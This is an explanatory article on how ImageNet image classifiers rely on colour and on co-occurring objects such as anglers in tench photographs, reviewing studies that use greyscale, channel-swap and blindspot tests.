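# Colour and co-occurring-object biases in ImageNet classifiers

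## What is an ImageNet classifier, and when is a cue it uses a bias?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one category from a fixed list, such as "hummingbird" or "strawberry". It learns from labelled photographs, which contain more than the objects the labels name. Hummingbirds in photographs are often at a bird feeder, and strawberries are nearly always red. A classifier has a co-occurring-object bias if it relies too much on the feeder to recognise a hummingbird, and a colour bias if it relies too much on red to recognise a strawberry. Researchers have studied both biases mostly in classifiers trained on ImageNet, the collection of photographs that the field used to measure its progress through the 2010s. The main difficulty is deciding how much reliance is too much, since a feeder is a good sign that a hummingbird may be near.

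### Where the photographs came from

ImageNet dates from 2009. The version in general use, ImageNet-1k, followed in 2012 as the dataset for an annual competition, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) count 1,281,167 training images, with 732 to 1,300 per class (most classes are at or near the maximum), and 50 validation images per class. The organisers kept the labels of 100,000 test images secret, so most researchers report accuracy on the validation images.

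To collect images for a class, the organisers searched several search engines for its name and synonyms, then for longer phrases ("whippet dog") and translations into languages such as Chinese and Spanish. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then voted on whether each image contained the object. The resulting labels were accurate. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels.

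Nobody in this procedure controlled what else was in the frame. A feeder is a convenient place to photograph a hummingbird, so feeders ended up in the photographs too. The organisers gathered the validation images in the same way as the training images, so the same photographic habits affect both training and testing.

Each ImageNet image has one label, even if it shows several things. For a photograph of an angler holding a tench (a freshwater fish), the only right answer is "tench". Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that ImageNet has no "angler" or "person" class for the rest of the picture. The single label also makes some sensible answers count as mistakes. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, showed people the images that the network ResNet-101 had got wrong, together with its answers.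 When they accepted every answer that at least four of five judges found relevant, such as "wing" for a picture of an airliner, the error rate fell from 22.69% to 9.47%.

### From a photograph to a label

A modern classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose settings (the weights) come from training. Its last steps are easy to write down. From an image x the network computes a list of numbers φ_1(x), …, φ_D(x), the activations of its penultimate layer. Each of these is a neural feature, and ResNet-50, a much-used network, has 2,048 of them. Every class k then gets a raw score, its logit:

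f_k(x) = w_k1·φ_1(x) + w_k2·φ_2(x) + … + w_kD·φ_D(x) + b_k

The weight w_kj sets how much neural feature j counts for or against class k, and b_k is a constant. The softmax function turns the thousand logits into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

The logit is a sum, so a classifier can predict "hummingbird" from a feeder alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bird adds 6 to the hummingbird logit, the feeder adds 4, and the strongest rival class always scores 3. The classifier then predicts "hummingbird" for a bird at a feeder (10 to 3), a bird alone (6 to 3), and a feeder alone (4 to 3). Real neural features rarely divide so cleanly into bird and feeder, but evidence from every part of the image still goes into one total.

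Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct label. With the usual loss function, cross-entropy, each hummingbird photograph raises the hummingbird weight w_kj in proportion to (1 − p_k)·φ_j(x), where p_k is the probability that the classifier already gives to "hummingbird". Each photograph of something else lowers the same weight in proportion to p_k·φ_j(x). Neither expression depends on whether the neural feature φ_j responds to a bird or to red plastic. Photographs of feeders with other labels could reduce the classifier's reliance on feeders, but Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues report in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that the hummingbird feeder appears only under "hummingbird" in the training set. The factor (1 − p_k) also shrinks towards zero as p_k approaches 1, so a photograph that the classifier already identifies confidently from the feeder does little to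 strengthen the weights on features that respond to the bird.

The result can be a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. The paper's toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned to use location, whereas a person would have used shape. Both rules fit the training pictures perfectly, so testing on pictures with the same arrangement could not have shown which one the network had learned. ImageNet's validation set has the same limitation for many cues.

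### What makes a feature spurious

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), which sets out a taxonomy of the field, notes that terms like "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" are generally informal. Bell and Wang surveyed how 287 papers used "spurious". In statistics the word describes a correlation that is not causal, but only 12 of the papers relied on that meaning. More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise to new data (126 papers), it is irrelevant to the task (104), it does harm (80), or a human would not use it (53). A paper could count in several of these categories.

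These grounds can conflict for the same cue. A feeder is irrelevant to what a hummingbird is, but as a cue it generalises well to most photographs people are likely to take of hummingbirds, and birdwatchers look for feeders too.

Neuhaus and colleagues offer definitions that a researcher can test. A bird feeder is a *correlated feature* of the class "hummingbird" if the two often appear together in images but each also appears without the other. This depends only on the images, not on any classifier. The feeder becomes a *spurious feature* when a particular classifier has learned to use it as evidence for "hummingbird". It is a *harmful spurious feature* if the feeder alone, with no bird in the image, is enough to produce that prediction. With the invented numbers, a feeder worth 4 is harmful because it exceeds the rival's 3 on its own, while a feeder worth 2 would be spurious but not harmful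 in this sense.

The beak and wings are *core features*, visual properties that are part of the object itself. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2022) use the term more strictly, only for features that are "always a part of the object definition". They call a feature spurious if it is likely to accompany the object without being part of it. This definition does not distinguish between what the photographs contain and what a classifier does with that content.

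### Common, used, or the cause of a mistake

A cue that is common in the data misleads the classifier only if the classifier uses it and that use causes errors.

A cue can be fairly rare within a class and still be almost perfect evidence for it. Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images, and part of one in another 15%. But close to 100% of the training images with a feeder also contain a hummingbird, and that share matters more for classification than the share of hummingbird images with a feeder. Green leaves are common in animal images but are weak evidence of which animal is present, because they appear behind so many kinds.

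Counting training images does not show whether the classifier's output depends on a cue. In the class "basketball", Stock and Cisse found that about 55% of training images showed at least one white person and 53% at least one black person, so a count would not have revealed a problem. They then altered images in tiny steps designed to break the classifier's prediction. They treated images that kept their label after ten steps as prototypes of what the classifier had learned, and images that lost it after one step as poor fits. Of the prototypes they inspected, 78% included a black person and 44% a white person. Of the poor fits, about 20% included a black person and 90% a white person. They suspect that black people appear more often under "basketball" than under other classes, which would make their presence useful for predicting the label. This evidence is limited because it comes from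 a small selection of images in one class, and players differ in jerseys and settings as well as in skin colour. Stock and Cisse also tested pairs of web photographs in which skin colour was the main visible difference, and the predictions differed in the direction they expected.

A classifier can depend on a cue without making any errors. When a bird is at the feeder, the feeder pushes the classifier towards the right answer, and may make the difference if the bird is blurred. The cue causes a mistake only in an image where it leads the classifier to a wrong answer, such as one of an empty feeder or of a bee drinking at one. ImageNet has no class for bird feeders, so its validation set is a poor place to look for empty ones.

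Lower accuracy on hummingbirds without feeders also does not show that a classifier relies on feeders. A hummingbird away from a feeder may be farther from the camera and so appear smaller. Russakovsky and colleagues examined the errors of GoogLeNet, the winner of the 2014 competition, and attributed about 21% of them to objects that were very small or thin in the image and 13% to photographic filters.

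### Why colour is harder

A researcher who suspects that a classifier uses the feeder as a cue for a bird can look for photographs of feeders without birds and birds without feeders. Colour can't be separated from the object in this way because it occupies the same pixels, and a grey or repainted object may look unlike anything in the training set. The red of a strawberry is a core feature in the sense that it lies on the object, but it behaves like a correlated feature, since some strawberries are not red and many red things are not strawberries. Singla and Feizi asked crowd workers whether a visual attribute lay on the main object, on separate objects or in the background, and counted it as core if most chose the main object. By that rule, an object's colour is always core, even when a classifier relies on it far too much.

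How much a classifier should rely on colour depends on the class. Colour is a large part of what defines ImageNet classes such as "orange" and "green snake", so a classifier that ignored it there would be making a mistake. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016), which adds colour to greyscale photographs, found both among the classes where the added colour most improved a classifier's accuracy. Colour is a poor cue for vehicles, which come in any colour, and *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) reports that GoogLeNet did not rely on it for them.

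Strawberries are an intermediate case. In the same network, the neuron most relevant to that class responded to red objects, the next two to dots and bumps, and the fourth to a triangular shape. Unripe strawberries and greyscale photographs of strawberries did not activate the first neuron, and the network often misclassified them. Missing an unripe strawberry is a fault because it is still a strawberry, whereas a greyscale photograph lacks colour information that people also use.

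It is well established that people use colour to recognise objects. Psychologists call an object colour-diagnostic if it has a strong link to one colour, and *Square bananas, blue horses* cites a meta-analysis of 35 experiments in which colour improved human recognition, mostly for objects of this kind. The link comes in degrees, with no natural line between a colour that defines a class and one that is merely usual. In *Is "sky" bluer than "grass" is green?*, Keha, Henik and Kalanthroff (2026) had 298 people in Britain each pick the best-fitting colour for a random 76 of 143 words that earlier studies had used as colour-associated. Agreement averaged 81% but ranged from 36% to 100%.

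People can also make the same kind of mistake as classifiers. To compare human and machine accuracy, Russakovsky and colleagues gave annotators 13 example photographs of each class. If all 13 kelpies (an Australian dog breed) had black coats, an annotator could reject a brown one, although the full training set would have shown that kelpies can be brown.

### When context is good evidence

Context, meaning everything in the image outside the object, carries real information. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, trained networks on backgrounds alone, and these beat people by a large margin when the people also saw only the background. (With only the object visible, people beat the networks.)

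People rely on context most when the object is hard to see. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, showed volunteers a scene for a fifth of a second and asked them to name the object at a marked spot. For the smallest objects, accuracy was 14% when everything but the object was hidden, and 4.7 times as high when the whole scene was visible. For the largest objects, which people could mostly recognise without the scene, accuracy was only 1.1 times as high with it. When the experimenters pasted an object into a scene where it did not belong, people did worse than with no scene at all. A classifier's errors in strange settings therefore do not prove that it has a defect specific to machines.

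That pattern is roughly what probability theory recommends. If the look of the object and the look of the surroundings are independent once the class is known, then

log-odds of hummingbird = evidence from the object + log-odds given the surroundings alone

A feeder in a photograph should raise the starting odds that it shows a bird, but a clear view of a bee should override them. Using context becomes a fault when the surroundings count for more than an object in plain view, or when the classifier gives them a weight that was right for the training photographs but is wrong for the photographs it is used on.

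Labelling an empty feeder "hummingbird" is a fault on almost any reading, since the workers who checked ImageNet's labels voted on whether the object was in the image. Whether milder reliance on a cue counts as a bias depends on how the classifier is used. Bell and Wang observe that researchers who want a correlation to generalise rarely specify to which images, and no correlation holds across all possible images. A program that sorts a birdwatcher's holiday photographs loses little by counting feeders as evidence. If the same program is used with a camera that points at a feeder all day, the feeder is in every frame and gives no information about whether a hummingbird is there. With the invented numbers used earlier, the program would report a hummingbird all day.

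## Does a classifier need a person in the picture to recognise a tench?

The tench is probably the best-known example of a co-occurring-object bias in ImageNet. Anglers like to pose holding the fish, so photographs of the class tend to include a person, and in 2019 two research teams reported that networks trained on those photographs respond to the person. Later retellings simplified the finding and made it sound stronger. A 2020 post on the blog AI Weirdness describes researchers checking which pixels matter most when a network identifies a tench, and finding that it highlights human fingertips on a green background. The post explains that the network "assumes the fingers are part of the fish". The highlighted pixels alone do not show that the classifier recognises anglers and would fail without one.

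Evidence that a classifier uses hands to recognise a tench isn't enough to show that it needs them. A tench in a sharp close-up may be enough on its own, like the hummingbird that outscored its rival without the feeder. But if a dim or blurred tench adds only 2 to the tench logit and the rival class's logit is 3, the same classifier is right when hands add another 4 and wrong without them. Finding out whether it needs a person requires measuring its accuracy on pictures of tench without people.

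### Fingers on a greenish background

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, found the fingers with a network they had designed to show how much each part of a photograph contributes to the output. This is hard to tell in an ordinary network, because the units near the output draw on the whole image. Their network, BagNet, is a ResNet-50 in which filters one pixel wide replace most of the three-pixel ones, which limits how far information spreads across the image. Each feature depends only on a square patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version, in an image 224 pixels wide. The largest patch covers about 2% of the image.

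BagNet gives every patch a score for each of the 1,000 classes, then averages:

tench logit = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_N) / N

Here s_i is the tench score of patch i and N is the number of patches. The arrangement of the patches makes no difference. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a whole bicycle. Even so, the 33-pixel version included the right class in its top five predictions for 87.6% of images.

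To see what the network used as evidence for a class, Brendel and Bethge ran it on all the validation images and picked out the highest-scoring patches for each class. For tench, these patches often showed fingers in front of something greenish, because the photographs were of people holding up the fish like trophies.

This evidence is unusually direct because a patch's score is its actual contribution to the logit, not a later estimate. A patch of fingers raises BagNet's tench logit by the same amount whether or not there is a fish elsewhere in the picture. But Brendel and Bethge showed only the top seven patches for each version of the network, out of many thousands in the 50 tench images. The fish's flank fills far more patches than the fingertips do, so it could contribute more in total even if each of its patches scores lower. Tench are also olive-green, so some of the green behind the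 fingers may be fish.

BagNet may also rely on fingertips more than most networks do, because it can never process a whole fish at once. But Brendel and Bethge found that ordinary networks depend on much the same parts of an image. When they masked the 100 small squares that the 33-pixel BagNet scored highest, about 13% of the picture, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.29. Masks chosen by four standard methods for explaining ResNet-50 itself left that probability between 0.38 and 0.55. The deeper networks in the comparison combined distant parts of the image more, and small masks affected them less. These results are averages over many classes, so they make it likely, but do not prove, that an ordinary network also treats fingers as evidence for "tench".

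### A channel for hands holding fish

In *Summit*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) examined an ordinary network, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). Summit is a visualisation tool that summarises how a network processes all the images of a class. It tracks the network's channels, which are filters that scan an image and respond wherever a certain pattern appears. For each image, Summit records every channel's strongest response and keeps the top few channels in each layer. It then counts how many of the class's images each channel was kept for. It uses a similar count to find which channels in one layer feed most strongly into which channels in the next. The tool then draws a graph of the most important channels and connections, and shows each channel with image patches that activate it strongly, so a person can judge what it detects.

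In the early layers of the tench graph, Hohman and colleagues found no channels for fish or water but many for fingers, hands and people. Fish and scales first appeared in the sixth of the nine main layers, and those channels responded only to the body of the fish, not to its eyes, face or fins. One channel seemed to detect "hands holding fish". For comparison they chose the lionfish, which people rarely hold because its spines are venomous. Its graph had no people channels. (It had few channels for parts of a fish either, and many for stripes and quills.)

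Hohman and colleagues concluded that the tench prediction depends on the hands, but their counts do not establish this. A channel appears in the graph because tench photographs activate it strongly. A photograph of an angler will activate a person channel whether or not the network uses people as evidence for "tench". The final weights, w_kj in the logit formula, would settle the question, but the graph does not include them. The lionfish comparison has the same weakness, since photographs without people would not strongly activate person channels in either case. A channel for hands holding fish also partly detects the fish, in the pose in which it usually appears.

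Each study partly makes up for the other's limitations. BagNet counts fingers as evidence for "tench", but it is an unusual network. InceptionV1 is a standard network and clearly carries information about the angler through its layers. Together, the results are good evidence that ordinary classifiers use people to identify this class. Neither team measured accuracy on pictures of tench without people.

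### How many of the photographs contain people

Both teams noticed that most tench photographs show someone holding the fish, but neither published a count. The closest thing to a count is in *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022), for which 20 wildlife experts checked all 13,450 validation images of wild animals. Two experts reviewed the fish images, and an image counted as containing a person if either expert saw a person in it. Luccioni and Rolnick singled out five classes that anglers often photograph: tench, barracouta, coho salmon, sturgeon and gar.

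| Validation images | Number of images | Share with a person |
|---|---|---|
| The five classes above | 250 | 61.6% |
| The other 11 fish classes | 550 | about 8% |
| All 16 fish classes | 800 | 24.6% |
| All wild animals | 13,450 | 6.7% |

The second row follows from the first and third. The 61.6% is pooled, so the share for tench alone could be well above or below it.

The pooled figure also shows why a classifier could not reliably identify a tench just by recognising anglers. As with the hummingbird feeder, the cue's usefulness depends on how many of the photographs containing it belong to the class. Hands holding a fish narrow the choice to a few classes, but to distinguish a tench from a sturgeon the classifier needs something else, such as the look of the fish or of the place where people catch it.

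In the AI Weirdness post, BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, produced pictures of men holding something green and speckled when given "tench", and the men were more distinct than the fish. A generator learns to imitate its training photographs, so these pictures are evidence of what the photographs contain, not of what a classifier relies on.

### Tench in hands, in nets and underwater

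In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) define a blindspot as a group of images that share a description and on which a classifier does significantly worse. They took the Summit finding to imply that "tench without people holding them" is a blindspot, and tested this by measuring the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier with standard training.

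Plumb and colleagues first used a program to arrange all the tench photographs in the training set on a flat map, with images close together if the classifier's penultimate layer responded to them similarly. They coloured each point by the classifier's confidence in "tench". The classifier did about as well on tench in nets as on tench in people's hands. Its confidence was lower for tench underwater, at 84% on average, and lowest, at 10%, for a cluster of images that turned out to have the wrong label. They then collected 40 new pictures of each kind from Google Images and counted how many the classifier got right. The last column below gives the exact 95% confidence interval calculated from each count.

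| Tench | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a person's hands | 40 of 40 | 100% | 91–100% |
| In a net | 39 of 40 | 98% | 87–100% |
| Underwater | 35 of 40 | 88% | 73–96% |

Plumb and colleagues concluded that "tench without people" is too broad a description of the weakness, because the drop came from the underwater pictures. Even on those, the classifier was right seven times out of eight, so this classifier, at least, does not need an angler in the picture to recognise a tench.

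It is less clear why the classifier missed the other five. Nets also appear with caught fish, so in the net pictures the net may have served as a cue, as hands do in other pictures. The underwater pictures show neither nets nor hands, but they also have dimmer light and show the fish in a different pose, and the water may blur its outline. The lost accuracy could come from the missing angler, the harder view, or both. Photographs of tench lying on grass with nobody in the frame would separate these explanations better, as would copies of the angler photographs with the person edited out.

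### What 120 pictures can establish

With so few errors, chance could account for some of the differences. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, measures how easily. Between them, the hand-held and underwater groups contain 80 pictures and five errors, all of them underwater. If the classifier were equally good at both kinds, the probability of all five errors landing in the underwater group would be

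(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ≈ 0.027

Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. For nets versus underwater (one error versus five), p is about 0.20.

One more underwater error would have lowered the p-value from 0.055 to 0.026, and one fewer would have raised it to 0.12. The data are compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about one percentage point to about 25, so the result should not be read as a near miss or as proof that there is no difference. A researcher would need more than 100 pictures of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 97.5% to 87.5%.

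Underwater pictures had already seemed to be the odd ones out in Plumb and colleagues' map, so combining the other two groups is a fairer test of their proposal. The classifier got 79 of those 80 pictures right, against 35 of the 40 underwater pictures (p ≈ 0.015). This supports a real underwater weakness, though somewhat less strongly than such a p-value normally would, since there was more than one way to group the pictures.

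All these calculations treat the pictures as independent random samples of their kind, but web searches don't return random samples. Plumb and colleagues avoided the worst problem by choosing pictures that fit a description, without regard to how the classifier performed on them. But search engines tend to return clear, well-captioned photographs, and murkier underwater shots might have produced more errors. ImageNet's organisers also used search engines, so some of the pictures may have been in the training set, most likely those showing the common angler's pose.

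Captions can be wrong as well. Luccioni and Rolnick's experts rejected the labels of 12.3% of ImageNet's wild-animal images, and they partly blamed the photographers' own descriptions. If an underwater picture captioned "tench" really showed a carp, a classifier that correctly didn't label it a tench would have been marked wrong. The whole experiment had only six errors, so two or three such pictures would change the result.

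The tench example therefore supports a weaker claim than the popular one. Classifiers use people as evidence for "tench", and this may decide the label when the fish is hard to see, but in the one direct check a classifier usually recognised the tench without them. The Spurious ImageNet collection of Neuhaus and colleagues addresses the separate question of whether a person with no fish can trigger the label. It covers 100 classes, including tench.

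### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the three-way check on a classifier from 2025 or 2026. The nearest equivalent tests multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in words. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 list up to 32 things likely to appear alongside each object. For each thing, they used an object detector to find the 50 photographs of the object in which it was most evident and the 50 in which it was least evident. They asked each model, in three wordings, whether it could see the object. The gap is the difference in the share of "yes" answers between the two sets of photographs.

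| Model | Cue with the largest gap for tench | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Reeds | 22.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | Fishing rod | 18.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | Net | 10.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Dock | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Reeds | 5.3 |

All five models, including Qwen 3.5 from February 2026, recognised tench less often when something that usually accompanies the fish was absent. The strongest cue was never a person. People could still affect recognition, because a list of the strongest cues would omit a weaker effect, and would also omit people if GPT-4 never proposed them. The smaller gaps are uncertain because selecting the largest of many noisy differences tends to overstate the effect, and GPT-4o-mini's 5.3-point gap amounts to eight answers out of 150.

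*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that comes closer to what a retest would need. A vision transformer, a newer type of classifier, cuts the image into small squares (196 in the version described) and can still run if some are missing. The method deletes one square at a time, records how far the probability of the correct class falls, and compares the falls for squares inside a rectangle around the object with those for squares outside it. For a tench, this would detect reliance on the angler's face but not on the fingers, which wrap around the fish and so lie inside the rectangle. A retest would have to trace the outline of the fish and delete the whole hand at once, because deleting a single square leaves most of the hand in view.

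## How much do ImageNet classifiers depend on colour?

Researchers test how much a classifier relies on colour by converting photos to greyscale or giving them the wrong colours, then checking whether the classifier still labels them correctly. They edit the photos because a strawberry's colour, unlike a co-occurring object such as the angler in a photo of a fish, appears in every photo of the fruit.

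Published findings range from almost no dependence on colour to almost complete dependence. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the classifiers had to tell apart. Networks lose only a few per cent of their accuracy in greyscale when the task is to tell dogs from cars. But after a change of colours, one well-known network missed more than 90% of the school buses and all of the redbones (reddish hunting dogs) it had previously recognised.

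### Greyscale and swapped channels

A digital photograph stores three numbers for each pixel: the strengths of red, green and blue. Greyscale conversion replaces them with one brightness value, roughly

grey = 0.3 × red + 0.59 × green + 0.11 × blue

and copies it into all three channels, because the network expects three. Outlines, surface patterns and shading mostly survive. Hue disappears, and so does any boundary that only hue marked. A red of (200, 40, 40) and a leaf green of (40, 120, 40) become greys of 88 and 87, so a strawberry can fade into its leaves. A greyscale test therefore sometimes removes a little shape along with the colour.

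Channel swapping rearranges the red, green and blue values of each pixel. In one version, the red channel receives the green values, the green channel receives the blue, and the blue channel receives the red, which turns a red strawberry blue. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, chose this edit because it preserves texture and disturbs the image less than a photographic negative. They measured how far each edit shifted the distribution of pixel values in one dataset, on a scale where 0 means no change. Greyscale scored 0.06, swapping 0.10 and negatives 0.30.

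Swapping colour channels also changes an image's brightness, because green contributes more to brightness than blue does. A bright yellow bus, for example, can become a much darker magenta one. Swapping doesn't change black, white or grey, because their red, green and blue values are equal, so a zebra looks the same after any swap.

The usual score for these tests is relative accuracy, the accuracy on the altered images divided by the accuracy on the originals. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, report that a ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, classified 73.9% of ImageNet's validation images correctly in colour and 62.4% in greyscale. Its relative accuracy was

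62.4 / 73.9 ≈ 0.84

which means that it lost about 16% of its correct answers, or 11.5 percentage points. This is a net figure. If greyscale costs a classifier 20 images but happens to fix 5 others, relative accuracy reflects only the difference of 15. Some studies instead count how many of the originally correct images stay correct, and on the same images that share can never be higher than the relative accuracy.

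### Small average losses in 2017

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, compared how three networks of the time and three people sorted colour and greyscale photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as "dog", "chair" and "airplane". The people saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise to limit further processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on an answer.

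Greyscale cost the networks 4.81 percentage points on average and the people 1.88.

| Network or person | Loss in greyscale (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 7.72 | 6.55 to 8.90 |
| VGG-16 | 3.79 | 2.97 to 4.62 |
| GoogLeNet | 2.90 | 2.04 to 3.76 |
| Person 1 | 0.47 | −2.91 to 3.85 |
| Person 2 | 1.25 | −2.33 to 4.83 |
| Person 3 | 3.91 | 0.10 to 7.72 |

On average, the networks seem to depend on colour more than people do, but the third person lost more than VGG-16 or GoogLeNet. The intervals for the people are wide because each saw only 640 pictures of each kind. Three observers, one of them an author of the study, also cannot represent people in general. The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had learned from colour versions of the same pictures, which may have raised their scores in colour and exaggerated the loss.

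The choice of categories matters more than any of this. Eleven of the 16 categories are manufactured objects, five are animals, and none are foods.

### Foods, red dogs and school buses

GoogLeNet had the smallest loss of the three networks but did far worse on other things. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* reports GoogLeNet's results on greyscale versions of the ImageNet validation images by group of related classes. It uses group-level precision, which is the share of images the network places in a group that belong there. A lemon labelled "orange" still counts as correct because both are fruit.

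Precision fell by 67 percentage points for dishes, 60 for fruits and 43 for vegetables. It fell by only 3 points each for wheeled vehicles and structures, and not at all for seats and electronic equipment. Objects in these last four groups came in a wide range of colours in the training photographs.

According to the paper, the network mostly mistook greyscale food for tableware, cookware, containers, fungi or fish. These mistakes lower recall (the share of food images that the network classifies as food) rather than precision, so it is not entirely clear which of the two the figures measure. Some of the wrong answers may also be defensible, since a photograph of a meal usually contains tableware.

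A few manufactured objects lost as much as the foods: 84 points for lifeboats, 58 for tennis balls, 48 for jack-o'-lanterns and 42 for lipsticks. Each of the four appeared in one particular colour in its training photographs. These losses are more worrying than those for fruit, because a lifeboat or a carved pumpkin keeps its distinctive shape in greyscale.

*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) explains single predictions by searching for the smallest part of an image that preserves a network's prediction. The method can remove red, green and blue separately at each pixel. For VGG16, the parts of school buses that remained were mostly yellow, while minivans were reduced mostly to edges, often without the car's original colour.

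To check this impression, they swapped the channels in two ways, one turning yellow into magenta and the other into cyan. They then counted how many correctly classified validation images kept their label. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Class | Correct in normal colours | Still correct after each swap | Average share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redbone | 31 | 0 and 0 | 0% |
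| Orange | 35 | 1 and 0 | 1.4% |
| School bus | 42 | 4 and 3 | 8.3% |
| Minivan | 21 | 15 and 20 | 83.3% |
| Tractor | 37 | 34 and 37 | 95.9% |
| Weimaraner | 44 | 41 and 44 | 96.6% |
| Zebra | 47 | 47 and 47 | 100% |

In 80 of the 1,000 classes, at least 75% of the correct labels disappeared. Wagner and colleagues list the 19 worst-affected classes. Ten are dog breeds, most with red, tan or brown in their coats, and seven are foods. The other two are the goldfinch and rapeseed, a crop with bright yellow flowers.

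Their list of the least-affected classes is harder to interpret. It includes the grey Weimaraner, the white Sealyham terrier and the zebra, whose coats barely change under the swap, so these results do not show that the network ignores colour. It may well use grey to recognise a Weimaraner. Tractors are better evidence that it ignores colour, since they come in strong colours that the swap does change.

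An average over all 1,000 ImageNet classes can hide a large effect on 80 of them. If those 80 classes lose three-quarters of their correct labels and the rest lose none, the overall loss is only about 6%. Similarly, the average for a single class can hide differences within it, such as between pink hogs and brown ones.

### The 2025 suppression study

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured how much 20 people and 12 networks depended on colour, shape and texture. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, such as GoogLeNet and ResNet.) They took 50 ImageNet validation images for each of 16 everyday categories and made four altered copies of each. One copy was in greyscale. Another they passed through a bilateral filter, which smooths fine surface detail but keeps strong edges. For the other two, they cut the image into a 3-by-3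 or 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces. The coarse shuffle breaks up the overall outline, and the fine one also breaks up parts such as an ear or a wheel.

Each person saw only one version of any image, again for a fifth of a second, and picked a name from an alphabetical grid or clicked "not clear". For the networks, Burgert and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category and counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total was above 0.5. The first column of figures below is plain accuracy, and the rest are relative accuracies.

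| Observer | Original images | Greyscale | Texture smoothed | Fine shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.954 | 0.924 | 0.795 | 0.276 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.931 | 0.948 | 0.867 | 0.618 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.881 | 0.859 | 0.761 | 0.217 |
| EfficientNet | 0.856 | 0.987 | 0.892 | 0.240 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.940 | 0.969 | 0.925 | 0.647 |
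| ViT | 0.929 | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.636 |
| CLIP ViT | 0.936 | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.758 |

People gave essentially as many correct answers in greyscale as in colour. The standard ResNet-50 lost 7.6% of its correct answers, and the same architecture lost 5.2% when trained with a modern recipe that makes many more passes through the data and randomly edits the training photographs. CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text, lost 1.6%.

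Newer networks are not always less dependent on colour. MobileNetV3, a compact network also trained with a modern recipe, lost 14%, nearly twice as much as the standard ResNet-50. EfficientNet held up better than CLIP in greyscale, but the fine shuffle greatly reduced its accuracy, so a network can depend little on colour and still depend heavily on another cue. Modern training may also help partly because, as Burgert and colleagues caution, some of the random edits used in training resemble the edits in their test.

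The 0.5 threshold slightly lowered the networks' relative accuracy. When Burgert and colleagues took the highest-scoring category instead, the relative accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 in greyscale rose from 0.924 to 0.944.

The selection of images probably had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Burgert and colleagues mostly picked the images that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence, which tend to contain plenty of evidence. Colour determines the answer only where the other evidence is weak, as the hands do when a tench is dim or blurred. Relative accuracy measures how often the classifier needs a cue, so using easy images makes every cue look less necessary.

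### The dispute about texture

The title of the 2025 study is a reply to an influential 2019 paper in which a team that also included Geirhos argued that ImageNet-trained CNNs favour texture over shape. The team made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly identified the images by shape, while the networks mostly classified them by texture.

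Burgert and colleagues object that the "texture" in these composites also carried colour and small pieces of shape, so some of the apparent preference for texture could have been a preference for colour. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it more space in the image. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. More generally, a network's preference between two conflicting cues does not show how much it depends on either of them in an ordinary photograph.

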